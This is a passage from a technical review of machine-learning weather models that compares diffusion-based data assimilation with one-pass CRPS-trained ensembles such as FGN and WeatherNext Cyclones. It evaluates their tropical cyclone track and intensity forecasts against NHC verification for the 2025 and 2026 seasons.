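2. Each member receives a weight according to how well that average fits the new observations.
3. The filter draws 256 members at random in proportion to the weights, so good members appear several times and poor ones vanish.
4. Guided sampling draws a new state for each, using the observations and an estimate of V.

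Savary and colleagues flatten the weights until the effective sample size is between 60 and 70 members, so that a few members don't receive nearly all the weight. This biases the posterior.

GenCast treats the past states it receives as exact. *EnJoi* (Moreau and Lelarge, 2026) tested this assumption with a one-dimensional fluid equation and ten ensemble members. When the starting state was blurred, filters that treated it as exact were slow to correct their errors, even with measurements at half of the grid points. They recovered quickly when they allowed for error in that state or assumed smaller observation errors. With the same settings, however, they followed the errors in noisy measurements too closely, or drifted away when no data arrived. No fixed setting worked in all three cases.

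Their alternative learns the past and next states together and uses the spread of the ensemble to set how far the past state may move, so the correction can be larger where the members differ more. Moreau and Lelarge report better reconstructions in simulations of fluids and road traffic, especially with few and unevenly placed observations. They did not test the method on weather.

### How accurate the analyses are

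Rozet and Louppe first tested their method on problems small enough to check. On the Lorenz system, a chaotic model with three variables, it accurately reproduced the posterior when compared with a particle filter using 65,536 members, which is close to exact. This included a case where four different histories fitted the same data. The method also reconstructed a turbulent two-dimensional flow on a 64 by 64 grid from coarse measurements at every fourth time step, whereas the standard approximation produced flows that did not match the measurements. Each state of that flow has about 8,000 numbers, compared with tens of millions for the weather.

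The global systems differ widely in their tests:

| System | Grid spacing | Observations | Source of the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDA | 0.25° | 1,000 to 40,000 complete columns of the atmosphere | ERA5, without error |
| Appa | 0.25° | Surface weather at about 10,000 station positions, upper-air fields along simulated satellite paths | ERA5, with random error |
| GAP | 1° | Weather balloons and surface stations; a second run with perfect observations | Real measurements; reanalysis |
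| GenCast particle filter | 1° | Temperature at all levels, at one point every four degrees | ERA5, with an error of 0.1°C |

DiffDA gives the clearest measure of how much lead time a forecast loses by starting from a learned analysis. When GraphCast started from DiffDA's analysis with 10,000 observed columns, about 1 per cent of the grid, its two-day errors in temperature and pressure height were smaller than its three-day errors when started from ERA5. The loss was therefore less than 24 hours. With 40,000 columns, it was less than 12 hours. A loss of this size matters because GenCast's storm-track lead over ENS in 2019 was only about 12 hours.

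The loss could be larger in continuous use. When DiffDA alternated between assimilation and six-hour forecasts, its errors built up, and they grew fastest when the observations always came from the same places. Its errors in near-surface temperature eventually exceeded those from interpolating the observations.

Appa's errors shrank as the observation window lengthened, but levelled off after about 24 hours. Andry and colleagues list several possible causes, including the assumed noise, the linear approximation of H and the loss of detail in compression. When Appa generated a whole forecast at once from past observations, its skill fell to the level of random climate states within about two days. Generating the forecast in six-hour steps from complete states worked much better, but was still slightly less skilful than specialised forecasting models.

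The GenCast filter's error levelled off after about a week, well below that of GenCast forecasts without observations. This was also true for wind and pressure height, although the filter received only temperatures. The comparison is easy, because any system that receives new data every 12 hours should easily beat a week-old forecast. Every ensemble member also started from the exact ERA5 state from which the observations came, so the test does not show whether the filter can recover from a poor start.

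GAP has the strongest result. Yang and colleagues report that its analyses over 2020 were about as accurate as the operational analysis that starts ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, using less than 1 per cent of the usual number of observations. They measured accuracy as distance from the ERA5 reanalysis. This favours GAP because it learned its climate from reanalysis data, which ECMWF's operational analyses do not match exactly, and because ERA5 also draws on balloon and station reports, the same kinds of data that GAP receives in its run with real observations. A fairer comparison would use observations that neither system had assimilated.

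### Whether the spread is right

GAP is the only one of the four global systems with encouraging evidence on spread. The spread of its analyses matched the size and location of their errors well, with both real and perfect observations. Yang and colleagues tuned the strength of the pull towards the data to get the best CRPS in unobserved areas, which probably helped. In GAP's forecasts, the spread was too wide for the first few days and then approached the error.

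DiffDA treats every observation as exact. In the storm example, this would put all members at 60 kilometres with no spread. A faulty instrument would also distort the analysis, because the method doesn't check the data. Andry and colleagues say they have not yet evaluated Appa's calibration and that their approximations may harm it.

The assumed observation error is also a choice. According to Moreau and Lelarge, it is common to tune R and give it a value different from the real error. In the storm example, halving the assumed error to 25 kilometres would move the posterior mean from 48 to 56 kilometres and reduce its standard deviation from 45 to 24, even though the observation would be no more accurate.

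### Real measurements and satellites

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulated observations, which are easier to use than real ones. They are taken from the same reanalysis used as the truth, so they have no unknown biases and correspond exactly to the model's variables. Real temperature measurements usually have errors well above the 0.1°C in the GenCast test.

Satellite observations pose the largest problem. ECMWF processes about 60 million quality-controlled observations a day from some 90 satellite instruments, according to Andry and colleagues. Many of these instruments measure radiation, which depends on temperature, moisture and cloud through a deep layer of air. Guided sampling can in principle use any measurement for which H is known and differentiable. In practice, GAP's H only reads off the values of model variables, and Appa's simulated satellites measure model variables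 such as wind and humidity directly. DiffDA cannot use satellite images at all. GAP's real observations come from balloons and surface stations, which are mostly on land, while tropical storms spend most of their lives over the ocean.

Some regional and near-surface studies have used real observations. *Generative Data Assimilation of Sparse Weather Station Observations at Kilometer Scales* (2024) applied score-based assimilation to weather station data, using a diffusion model trained on a high-resolution regional reanalysis. *Benchmarking Generative Models for Near-Surface Data Assimilation on Real Station Observations* (2026) compares classical assimilation with guided diffusion and flow-matching models. D-Flow, one of the methods compared, repeatedly adjusts the starting noise until the finished sample fits the observations, instead of pulling the sample toward them during sampling. Each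 adjustment requires differentiating through the whole sampling process.

Guidance is also slow. On one graphics processor, Appa generates a 25-hour window in about 20 seconds without observations, but takes about an hour and a quarter when fitting observations throughout. Much of the extra time goes into decompressing the state at every step to compare it with the data. Several processors can work on different windows at once, but each window still takes that long. DiffDA needs about 15 minutes per analysis on one processor. Either would be a significant delay for a learned ensemble that runs in 20 minutes.

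### Networks trained on observations

Other systems learn to forecast from observations without diffusion. Aardvark Weather and ECMWF's GraphDOP do this without first estimating a complete analysis, as Andry and colleagues describe. GraphDOP learns from observations instead of a reanalysis. FuXi Weather uses separate trained networks for assimilation and forecasting. A related scheme, FuXi-DA, is deterministic, so it returns a single analysis without a measure of its uncertainty.

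A network trained on real measurements can learn an instrument's biases and how its measurements relate to the weather without the formulas for H and R that guidance requires. But the network depends on the instruments it trained with, while a guided diffusion model can use a new satellite as soon as someone has written down H and R for it.

### Evidence on tropical storms

No study of these diffusion systems has shown that guiding a model with observations improves storm tracks. The closest case is GAP's three-day forecast of Typhoon In-Fa, which struck China in July 2021. Individual members had sharp, realistic wind and pressure patterns close to the reanalysis, and the spread reflected uncertainty about the storm's position. However, Yang and colleagues report no track error and do not compare the tracks with another system's, and GAP's one-degree grid is too coarse to resolve a storm's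 core. Appa has a finer grid, but its compressed states lose energy at wavelengths below about 1,000 kilometres, and most storms are smaller than that.

*Global kilometre-scale tropical cyclone inner-core vector winds from sparse scalar CYGNSS observations* (2026) trained a diffusion model on simulated storms with a grid spacing of 1.5 kilometres. The model reconstructs wind speed and direction around the centre of real storms from the CYGNSS satellites' scattered measurements of surface wind speed. Better estimates of these winds could improve the starting state for forecasts of a storm's strength, but they would probably do less for forecasts of its track, which depends mainly on the steering flow.

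Some typhoon forecasters already combine learned models with satellite radiation data, but they use conventional assimilation to do it. *ML-Physical Fusion Models Are Accelerating the Paradigm Shift in Operational Typhoon Forecasting* (2025) assimilated measurements from the Chinese weather satellite Fengyun-4B for a hybrid of the learned model FuXi and a physics-based typhoon model. It compared using all the satellite's cloud-free data with using only the data from areas where small errors would grow most, at two densities. Clouds cover much of the storm, so most of the cloud-free data describe its surroundings.

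Researchers could test how observation guidance affects track forecasts by running GenCast on the same storms twice, once from a guided analysis and once from ECMWF's operational analysis, and comparing the track errors and ensemble spread. Both runs would use the same forecast model, so any difference would come from the starting states.

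## Generating members in one network pass

GenCast needs 39 network passes per step, which slows both ordinary forecasting and guided assimilation. The learned ensembles that Google and ECMWF now run daily need only one pass per step. Google's WeatherNext 2 and WeatherNext Cyclones use the functional generative network (FGN) from *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, and ECMWF's AIFS ENS uses a related design.

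Speed is the most obvious reason for the change, since FGN produces a 15-day member in about an eighth of GenCast's time. Using a single pass per step also reduces the computation needed to train on rollouts, because training has to work back through every pass to adjust the weights. FGN's last training stage uses rollouts of up to eight six-hour steps, or eight passes per member, while GenCast would need 156 passes to cover the same two days. The developers found that this stage improved FGN but was not essential.

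FGN takes less computation per member than GenCast but more to train. Each of its four networks took about 490 chip-days to train, or 1,960 in all, while GenCast's final run took about 160, though the chips were not all of the same type. FGN saves about seven minutes per member, so a service running 50 members four times a day would need about five years to recover the extra 1,800 chip-days. With 1,000 members four times a day, it would take three months. Some of the extra training is due to FGN's larger network rather than the one-pass method.

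### A random vector in every layer

FGN keeps most of GenCast's architecture, including the encoder, the mesh and the graph transformer. Its input is the last two weather states, with no noisy version of the next state to clean up. The randomness enters through a routine operation called layer normalisation, in which each layer brings its values h to a standard size and then applies a scale s and an offset b:

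h′ = s(ε) · h + b(ε)

In GenCast, s and b depend on the noise level. In FGN they depend on ε, a vector of 32 random numbers from the standard bell curve. Changing s and b has the same effect as changing the network's weights, so the developers describe each member as the output of a slightly different network:

θ = θ* + Δε

Here θ* is the average set of weights, and the matrix Δ sets how the 32 numbers alter them. Training adjusts both.

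The same vector goes to every layer and every point on the globe. If one value in a layer represented the strength of the trade winds, a random scale of 1.1 would strengthen them by 10 per cent across a whole ocean, instead of adding an unrelated gust at each grid point. Values in real networks rarely have such clear meanings, but the perturbations are similarly global. Each member gets a new vector at every step, so its entire 15-day forecast depends on 1,920 random numbers, whereas GenCast starts each step from about 87 million.

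The four networks represent a different kind of uncertainty. They have the same design but started training from different random weights, so their predictions differ where the training data don't determine the right answer. Each member uses one network for its whole forecast, and a 56-member ensemble has 14 members from each network.

FGN does not explicitly represent uncertainty in the starting analysis, because all members start from the same states. A referee of the later paper on WeatherNext Cyclones could not see how the method captured this uncertainty, and Alet and colleagues agreed and corrected the text.

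### Training on pairs of members

FGN trains on the fair version of CRPS, computed from only two members. For one field at one grid point, with member values x₁ and x₂ and the true value y, the loss is

L = ½|x₁ − y| + ½|x₂ − y| − ½|x₁ − x₂|

The last term lowers the loss as the members move apart. If the truth lies between them, the three terms cancel and the loss is zero. If the truth lies outside that range, the loss is the distance from the truth to the nearer member.

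The network cannot avoid loss by always placing the two members far apart on opposite sides, because it produces both from independent random vectors, and about half the time they would land on the same side. For example, suppose a storm goes 200 kilometres left or right with equal probability, and each member independently lands on a random side at a fixed distance from the centre line. The table gives the average loss in kilometres.

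| Distance of the members from the centre line | 0 km | 100 km | 200 km | 300 km | 400 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with the last term | 200 | 150 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
| Loss without it | 200 | 200 | 200 | 300 | 400 |

The last term makes the loss smallest when the members go where the real storm goes. Without it, members that all collapse onto the centre line would score as well as members with the right spread.

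The fair CRPS matters most in an ensemble this small. With two members, the last term of the ordinary CRPS is only half as large as in the fair version. If the storm goes right with a probability of 70 per cent, two members drawn with the correct odds have an average ordinary score of 126 kilometres, while two members that always go right score 120. Lower scores are better, so training on the ordinary score would favour collapse. The fair score ranks the members with the correct odds ahead of those that always go right.

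One referee asked why the developers used only two members. The developers reply in the *Peer Review File* that two already give the correct loss on average, and that more would only reduce the random error in each training step. They preferred to use the computation to cover a wider range of weather situations.

### Can separate points make a whole storm?

The loss scores each field at each grid point separately and averages the results, so a low loss does not guarantee that the values at different points are consistent with one another. For example, a storm might be certain to hit exactly one of two towns, one on each side of its current heading, with an equal chance of hitting either. A forecast that draws the outcome for each town independently can give both the correct 50 per cent chance and so get the best possible expected score at each. But about a quarter of its members will contain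 two storms, and another quarter will contain none.

A referee of WeatherNext Cyclones objected that an ensemble could be well calibrated at every point and still have unrealistic patterns of wind and pressure, or drift away from plausible weather in a long rollout. The referee suggested that diffusion might preserve these patterns better because it learns to generate the whole state together.

The developers argue that 32 random numbers cannot supply independent randomness for each place. All the variation in the forecast's 87 million values comes from those 32 numbers, through weights that every location shares. The developers suspect that the easiest way for such a network to score well everywhere is to learn how the places depend on each other. They present this as intuition, without a proof, and told the referee that a full investigation was outside the scope of the paper.

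The tests mostly support them. Scoring the maximum of a field over a region penalises the coin-toss forecast, because some of its members have no storm anywhere. On such regional maxima, FGN's CRPS was on average 7.5 per cent lower than GenCast's, and on regional averages it was 8.7 per cent lower. FGN was better in at least 99 per cent of the combinations of region size, field and lead time. Its CRPS was also 4.8 per cent lower for wind speed, which depends on two wind components that the loss scores separately, and 7.8 per cent lower for the thickness between the 300 and 500 hPa levels, which the storm tracker uses to find warm cores. Both advantages were largest at short lead times and fell to one or two per cent at the longest.

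Storm tracks test this more directly. When Alet and colleagues ran TempestExtremes on the weather fields of WeatherNext Cyclones, the tracks were nearly as accurate as those from the model's own storm outputs. Accurate tracks require a pressure minimum with a warm core above it to persist from step to step. Because each point is scored separately, the network would produce such a storm only if it had learned to coordinate the points.

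FGN's fields are not blurred, even after 15 days, but the power spectra of some have too much energy at short wavelengths, with a spike at about 100 kilometres. This is close to the spacing of the network's mesh, and in maps of upper-level humidity it appears as a faint honeycomb. The developers think the short random vector may correlate neighbouring points slightly too strongly, and that a somewhat longer one might remove the pattern. They also had to discard one trained network because some of its rollouts became unstable. They found the problem from its average spectra on validation data and retrained with different random starting weights.

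The referee accepted the added tests in the second round. Another referee remarked that derived quantities such as wind speed are not the most direct check of how variables depend on each other. Drift beyond 15 days remains an open question because the developers left longer rollouts to future work.

### FGN against GenCast

The developers compared FGN with the operational version of GenCast on 2023 weather. Both systems had 56 members, started from the same ECMWF analyses at all four daily start times, and were scored against those analyses. These shared conditions make the comparison cleaner than the original one between GenCast and ENS. FGN had the lower CRPS in 99.9 per cent of the combinations of field, level and lead time. Its CRPS was 6.5 per cent lower on average and 18 per cent lower at most. Its spread also matched its error slightly better over the first five to seven days.

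FGN's average predicted storm position was as accurate three days ahead as GenCast's was two days ahead. This advantage of about a day lasted until five and a half days ahead. A version of FGN with 12-hour steps showed that FGN's shorter time step accounts for part of the advantage, and possibly all of it in the first two days.

FGN's advantage could also come from its size, since its four networks have about 720 million weights in total and GenCast has 57 million. To check this, the developers tested a single network with GenCast's width and depth and no rollout training, and it still beat GenCast on almost every measure. The one-pass method is therefore at least as accurate as this diffusion model, and probably more accurate.

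### Teaching the network about storms

WeatherNext Cyclones extends FGN to predict storms directly. It was trained on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and best-track records of nearly 5,000 storms, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper in *Nature* on 6 August. Google released the code and trained weights at the same time. On Google's Weather Lab site, the model's forecasts are called FNV3.

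A best track is a short table of numbers, while the network uses grids, so Alet and colleagues convert each storm into extra fields. One field shows where storms exist, with a smooth bump that reaches 1 at each storm's centre. Other fields hold the maximum wind, the central pressure, the radius of the strongest winds, and how far winds of 34, 50 and 64 knots extend in each of four directions. These other fields have values only near a storm, and the loss excludes them elsewhere. The conversion uses a radius of 120 kilometres, which covers several grid cells but is small enough that the areas of two storms in the historical record never overlap.

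Missing values are a problem for diffusion models. A denoiser takes a noisy version of its target as input, so the empty parts of a wind-strength field would need placeholder numbers, and the network could then locate the storm from where the placeholders stop. The developers believe heavy tuning might solve this, but FGN avoids the problem because its input contains no version of the target.

The network first learns to predict the weather alone. Only the new storm outputs are then trained for 5,000 steps, before the whole network is trained together. The storm fields get up to ten times the normal weight in the loss, because they cover so little of the globe. During a forecast, the predicted weather feeds into the next step but the predicted storm fields do not.

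A tracking program turns the storm fields back into a track. It starts from the storm's observed position and follows the bump in the existence field from step to step, ignoring candidates below 0.3, a threshold the developers set by judgement. It can place the centre between grid points and reads the storm's strength and size from the other fields at that position. The first version averaged these values over the surrounding area, which smoothed the wind radii. An upgrade on 25 September 2025 replaced the averaging with interpolation and added a rule against jumps between storms. On 2025 storms, the upgrade improved the strength estimates and greatly improved the wind radii, while the tracks stayed similar.

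### What the storm data contribute

A referee asked why one network had to produce both the weather and the storm outputs, since the storm outputs don't affect the next step and a separate model could estimate storms from a finished weather forecast. Alet and colleagues answered that 5,000 storms are too few to learn from alone, and that a shared network can reuse what it has learned from the far larger weather record. They also ran two experiments on storms from 2023.

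- They ran TempestExtremes on the weather fields of two networks, one with storm data in its training and one without. The storm data reduced track error only slightly, with a significant difference from five and a quarter to seven days ahead, and hardly changed the error in strength.
- They compared TempestExtremes with the new tracker on the same network. The new tracker was slightly more accurate at short lead times, when the 28-kilometre grid spacing is a large part of the total error, and it was better on strength throughout.

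Most of the model's skill at predicting tracks therefore comes from FGN's weather forecast. In their reply, the developers call the track improvement from shared training significant, but in the paper's supplement they call it marginal, which is closer to the results.

The experiments do not fully settle the referee's point about storm strength, because neither tests a separately trained storm model. AIFS-TC, the correction described earlier, is one, and its wind errors in 2025 were nearly as small as FNV3's. A shared network is convenient, but a separate model can apparently predict a storm's strength well too.

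### Results for 2023 to 2025

For each test year, Alet and colleagues retrained the model on data through the end of the previous year. Their comparison with ENS is more current than GenCast's because about three quarters of the storms worldwide came after the June 2023 ENS upgrade.

In 2023 and 2024, the average track error of WeatherNext Cyclones forecasts took 27 hours longer than that of ENS to reach 300 kilometres, which is equivalent to an error about 100 kilometres smaller. ENS had gained about 22 hours and 65 kilometres between 2005–2014 and 2015–2024, which is the basis for Google's claim of a decade of progress. However, WeatherNext Cyclones was trained on ECMWF's analyses and starts its forecasts from them, so it benefits from some of the progress that improved ENS. On global weather in 2023, its CRPS was lower than that of ENS in 99.2 per cent of combinations, by 10.8 per cent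 on average.

Its track probabilities were also more reliable than those of ENS and GenCast. There is less evidence for longer forecasts. A referee noted that the model was presented as forecasting up to 15 days ahead, but the paper included little about storms beyond day five. The developers replied that few storms last more than a week and that ENS tracks end at ten days.

The regional hurricane models run on much finer grids. The leading American one, HAFS, covers part of an ocean at 6 kilometres and follows the storm with a 2-kilometre inner grid. In the North Atlantic and eastern Pacific, WeatherNext Cyclones had lower track errors than HAFS and the older models HWRF and HMON at every lead time up to five days. Its developers discussed three reasons with NHC forecasters. A regional model can lose some of the large-scale steering flow where its grids join, its physics is tuned partly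 to predict storm strength, and it gives one forecast instead of an ensemble average.

More surprisingly, the 28-kilometre model also had lower errors in storm strength at almost every lead time. Its average error reached 15 knots at a lead time 40 hours longer than HWRF's. Its advantage over HAFS was less consistent, and maps of individual cases show HAFS with lower errors fairly often. The network must infer a storm's peak winds from the surrounding weather, and Google DeepMind says that how it does this so well is an open research question.

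A smaller version with a one-degree grid (about 111 kilometres) was less accurate than the full model but mostly better than the earlier systems on track, strength and wind extent. The track result is plausible because the airflow that steers a storm is much larger than a grid cell. The smaller version's ensembles had too much spread at short lead times.

The 2025 test covers only the North Atlantic and eastern Pacific, because best tracks elsewhere were still provisional. It also scores only single values, such as the average position, and not probabilities. Google DeepMind's chart of all three years shows a three-day track error of around 100 kilometres each year, well below that of ENS.

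### AIFS ENS and FuXi-ENS

ECMWF also chose CRPS training over diffusion for AIFS ENS. If the system needed 39 passes per step, as GenCast does, its estimated thousandfold energy saving would shrink to roughly 26-fold, assuming each pass used the same amount of energy.

The research model behind it, AIFS-CRPS, differs from FGN in two ways. Its random numbers vary from place to place, which introduces unwanted detail at the smallest scales. According to the developers of WeatherNext Cyclones, ECMWF had to suppress this detail with a filter and an extra penalty in training. AIFS-CRPS also uses what Liu and colleagues call an "almost fair" CRPS. A completely fair score can leave a bad member unpenalized. With two members, for example, the loss is zero if one is exactly right, however wrong the other is. Mixing in a small share of the ordinary score fixes this.

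FuXi-ENS, from Fudan University in Shanghai, instead uses a network to generate perturbations that depend on the weather of the day. Liu and colleagues compared its 48 members with the 51 of ENS on all 90 tropical cyclones of 2018. FuXi-ENS had lower track errors over five days. Both systems' forecast storms tended to lag behind the real ones, with a larger lag in ENS.

FuXi-ENS's error exceeded its spread in most five-day forecasts, which suggests overconfidence, although Liu and colleagues count its narrower spread as an advantage. ENS had the opposite pattern. FuXi-ENS also had the advantage that ERA5 gives to forecasts started at midnight and noon. The significance test treated repeated forecasts of the same storm as independent, so it probably overstates the certainty of the result. Like other learned models, FuXi-ENS underestimated storm strength.

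### Faster diffusion

Distillation, which Price and colleagues suggest, could in the best case replace the diffusion model's 39 passes with a single pass from the starting noise to the finished sample. For the storm with two possible futures, the distilled network would have to reproduce the abrupt switch from one side to the other at a starting value of zero. This is hard for a smooth network, so starting values near zero could produce storms between the two sides.

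A consistency model similarly learns to produce the same finished sample from any point along a denoising path. Swift, a weather model by Stock, Arcomano and Kotamarthi (2026), applies this method to step-by-step forecasts.

Park and colleagues combined diffusion with CRPS training in September 2026 to address a weakness in training on CRPS alone. When a network had to predict the weather three or five days ahead in a single step, its errors on new data fell at first and then rose, while its errors on the training data kept falling, which is a sign of overfitting.

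Their remedy gives the network a hint during training. Along with the past weather, it receives a noisy version of the true future X:

Xₜ = (1 − t) X + t ε

At t = 1 the hint is pure noise and the method reduces to ordinary CRPS training. At lower t the hint contains part of the answer, but the network still generates several possible futures, which the fair CRPS scores. For the two-way storm, if t = 0.5 and the noisy value is 0.5, the chance that the storm goes right is 88 per cent. An ordinary denoiser would return the average, 152 kilometres to the right, where the storm never goes. Park and colleagues' network should instead place 88 per cent of its members 200 kilometres to the right and the rest 200 kilometres to the left. A real forecast starts at t = 1 and needs one pass, although more passes can refine the result.

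The hints help much more with longer steps. With FGN's architecture on a coarse grid, they reduced CRPS by 0.8 per cent for a 12-hour step and by 9.4 per cent for a three-day step. But a three-day forecast made in 12-hour steps still had a CRPS 16 per cent lower than one made in a single three-day step with hints. Operational models take steps of six or 12 hours, where the hints add little.

On a finer grid of 1.5 degrees, Park and colleagues trained two other one-pass models, MOSAIC and U-Cast, with and without the hints. The hints improved CRPS in 94 per cent of combinations for MOSAIC, which takes 24-hour steps, and in 82 per cent for U-Cast, which takes 12-hour steps. In the paper's reference scores, GenCast was still better than both improved models at one, three and ten days for 500 hPa height, which reflects the steering flow. GenCast runs on a still finer grid, so the comparison is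 uneven, but it shows that a one-pass model does not automatically beat a diffusion model.

Park and colleagues also tracked two hurricanes, Ian in 2022 and Michael in 2018, with 50 members each. The table gives the error of the average position.

| Storm and lead time | MOSAIC, CRPS only | MOSAIC with hints | U-Cast, CRPS only | U-Cast with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ian, 3 days | 89 km | 44 km | 59 km | 37 km |
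| Ian, 5 days | 189 km | 55 km | 245 km | 210 km |
| Michael, 3 days | 156 km | 68 km | 150 km | 107 km |
| Michael, 4 days | 231 km | 138 km | 308 km | 210 km |

The hints reduced the error in every case and also improved the track CRPS. But two storms with one starting time each are weak evidence, and Michael falls in the period the researchers used to choose between model versions. The improvement for MOSAIC is also much larger than one would expect from its gains on global weather, so part of it is probably luck.

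## The 2025 and 2026 storm seasons

Most of the public evidence on learned ensembles in live storm forecasting is about WeatherNext Cyclones, a generative model from Google DeepMind that does not use diffusion. Alet and colleagues began publishing its forecasts on the Weather Lab site on 12 June 2025, and forecasters at the NHC and the UK Met Office used them in real time. The live system generates 16 members from each of its four networks and keeps 50 of the 64. In 2026 Google added an ensemble of 1,000 members, according to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026).

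Live forecasting is a stricter test than retrospective forecasting because the developers cannot use observations that arrived late or adjust the model after seeing how a storm turned out.

### Track errors in 2025

The NHC scores its own forecasts and the main models after each season. The *Forecast Verification Report* for 2025 (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares them only on cases where every listed model had a forecast, using the shifted versions of the model forecasts that forecasters had before their deadline.

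The tables give average track errors in kilometres. The DeepMind column is for the average position of the WeatherNext Cyclones members. The corrected consensus (HCCA) combines several models, weights them by past performance and adjusts for their biases. The European column is for ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast, and the American columns are for the physics-based Global Forecast System (GFS) and the average of its ensemble.

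North Atlantic:

| Lead time | Cases | DeepMind | Official forecast | Corrected consensus | European | GFS | GFS ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 170 | 49 | 58 | 58 | 70 | 85 | 74 |
| 2 days | 135 | 77 | 91 | 97 | 121 | 146 | 127 |
| 3 days | 103 | 123 | 151 | 162 | 190 | 238 | 186 |
| 4 days | 78 | 207 | 211 | 219 | 234 | 410 | 271 |
| 5 days | 59 | 321 | 312 | 301 | 323 | 671 | 356 |

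Eastern North Pacific:

| Lead time | Cases | DeepMind | Official forecast | Corrected consensus | European | GFS | GFS ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 157 | 51 | 51 | 49 | 65 | 56 | 57 |
| 2 days | 116 | 72 | 76 | 80 | 100 | 101 | 95 |
| 3 days | 87 | 84 | 97 | 106 | 131 | 145 | 143 |
| 4 days | 66 | 105 | 144 | 151 | 185 | 220 | 223 |
| 5 days | 49 | 162 | 207 | 225 | 252 | 295 | 306 |

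In the Atlantic, DeepMind's error was 18 per cent lower than the official forecast's at three days but only slightly lower at four, and the corrected consensus had the lowest error at five days. In the Pacific, DeepMind's advantage over the official forecast grew to 27 per cent at four days, then fell to 22 per cent at five.

Google's claim of an extra day of accuracy held for part of the season. In the Atlantic, DeepMind's three-day error was about the same as the European model's two-day error, but at five days the two models were equally accurate. In the Pacific, DeepMind's four-day error matched the European model's error at a little over two days, a gain of nearly two days.

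The NHC also measures skill against a baseline called CLIPER5, which uses only past storm behaviour and the storm's recent motion:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline's error at five days in the Atlantic was 794 kilometres, so DeepMind's model had a skill of 60 per cent and the GFS 16 per cent.

The Atlantic sample is small. Forecasts start every six hours, so the 59 five-day cases cover less than 15 days of starting times, from a handful of long-lived storms. With so few cases, the nine-kilometre gap between DeepMind and the official forecast at five days is not meaningful. The 28-kilometre gap at three days is more convincing but still uncertain. If the difference between the two forecasts typically varies by 90 kilometres from case to case, and the 103 overlapping cases carry as much information as 20 independent ones, the average difference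 is uncertain by about 90/√20 = 20 kilometres. Better evidence is that the results from the two oceans agree with each other and with the retrospective tests on 2023 and 2024 storms.

The comparison also leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five Pacific ones, because DeepMind's forecasts were not available early in the season. The average of ENS, the main physics-based alternative, is missing too. NHC forecasters could see DeepMind's tracks while making the official forecast, so the two are not independent. The official 2025 track forecasts in the Pacific set accuracy records from one to five days ahead. The new guidance may have helped, but the baseline's errors were also 5 to 15 per cent below normal at most lead times, which suggests that the storms were easier to forecast.

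Several of the people who evaluate the model have also worked with its developers. Cangialosi and Martinez co-wrote the *Nature* paper on WeatherNext Cyclones, as did James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief whose running scores appear in most press coverage. The NHC applies the same rules to every model, so their involvement probably matters little for the averages, but fully independent verification would be useful.

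Scores published during a season can change. In early November 2025, WPLG Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) used Franklin's preliminary figures to report that DeepMind was the top model for track and strength in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. In the NHC's final tables, the corrected consensus had a lower five-day track error than DeepMind in the Atlantic, and the regional hurricane model HAFS had lower strength errors than DeepMind in the Pacific from 60 hours onwards.

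### Hurricane Melissa

Melissa became a tropical storm in the Caribbean on 21 October 2025. Slides from NOAA, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, described weak steering winds, wide disagreement among the models, and uncertainty about how quickly the storm would strengthen. A stronger storm usually extends higher into the atmosphere, so it is steered by winds at different levels than a weaker one. When the steering winds are weak, an error in forecast strength can therefore cause an error in forecast direction.

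The GFS wrongly forecast that Hurricane Melissa would turn out to sea. Its five-day track error averaged more than 800 kilometres, as the meteorologist Michael Lowry notes in Gizmodo's *This AI Aced Hurricane Season in 2025*. The official forecast of 24 October predicted that a major hurricane would cross western Jamaica, and its four-day position was wrong by only 20 kilometres. Melissa made landfall near New Hope, Jamaica, on 28 October. Over the whole storm, the official five-day error was roughly 170 kilometres, about half the 2020–2024 average. DeepMind's average track was as accurate as the official forecast or slightly better, and much more accurate than every other individual model.

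The models' differing forecasts formed a kind of ensemble, with the GFS predicting one track and DeepMind's model another. A simple average would have moved the forecast away from Jamaica. Forecasters did better by giving little weight to the GFS, but they had to judge in advance which model to trust.

Hurricane Melissa's winds peaked at 306 kilometres per hour, tying the Atlantic record. The Watchers' *Post-season NHC report finds Melissa tied for strongest Atlantic hurricane* lists a minimum pressure of 892 hPa and 95 deaths across the region, 45 of them in Jamaica. Google DeepMind says its model predicted the storm's rapid intensification and helped the NHC issue an early warning.

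That account is plausible, but the published scores for strength cover the whole season, not just Melissa. DeepMind's average wind error in the Atlantic was 12.3 knots at two days, compared with 13.1 for the official forecast. Both averaged 14.6 knots at three days, and DeepMind's error was slightly larger at five days, at 21.9 knots against 20.4. The season had 23 episodes of rapid intensification, in about a tenth of all forecasts, and the official five-day forecasts were nine knots too weak on average. Google cites events such as Melissa's intensification as a reason for moving to 1,000 ensemble members.

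### The 2026 season

A strong El Niño made the 2026 storm season quiet in the Atlantic and busy in the eastern Pacific. The Atlantic had ten named storms and only one hurricane, Isaias, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). The eastern Pacific had 20 named storms and ten hurricanes, eight of them major, according to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026).

*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports Franklin's scores up to 6 September, which pool storms from the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. DeepMind's model had the lowest track errors of all publicly available guidance. Its lead was clearest at four and five days, and its five-day error was as much as 30 per cent below the official forecast's. On storm strength it roughly matched the official forecast, and the corrected consensus did best. By mid-October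 DeepMind's model was still ahead of the official track forecast in both oceans.

Lowry gives no case numbers, and Franklin's figures include neither ECMWF's physics-based model nor its learned one. The Atlantic had not yet had a hurricane by 6 September, so Pacific storms probably dominated the average. DeepMind's model had also done best in the Pacific in 2025, so the 2026 result is good evidence that its strength there persists, but weak evidence that it has improved at five days in the Atlantic. The NHC published its full 2025 verification at the end of March 2026, so the full 2026 verification will probably appear in spring 2027.

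### Hurricane Isaias

Isaias became a hurricane on 7 October 2026 and struck near Destin, in the Florida Panhandle, two days later as a Category 2 storm. Conventional models at first predicted that it would hit southeastern Louisiana, roughly 300 kilometres further west, while DeepMind's forecasts favoured the western Panhandle from the start, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026).

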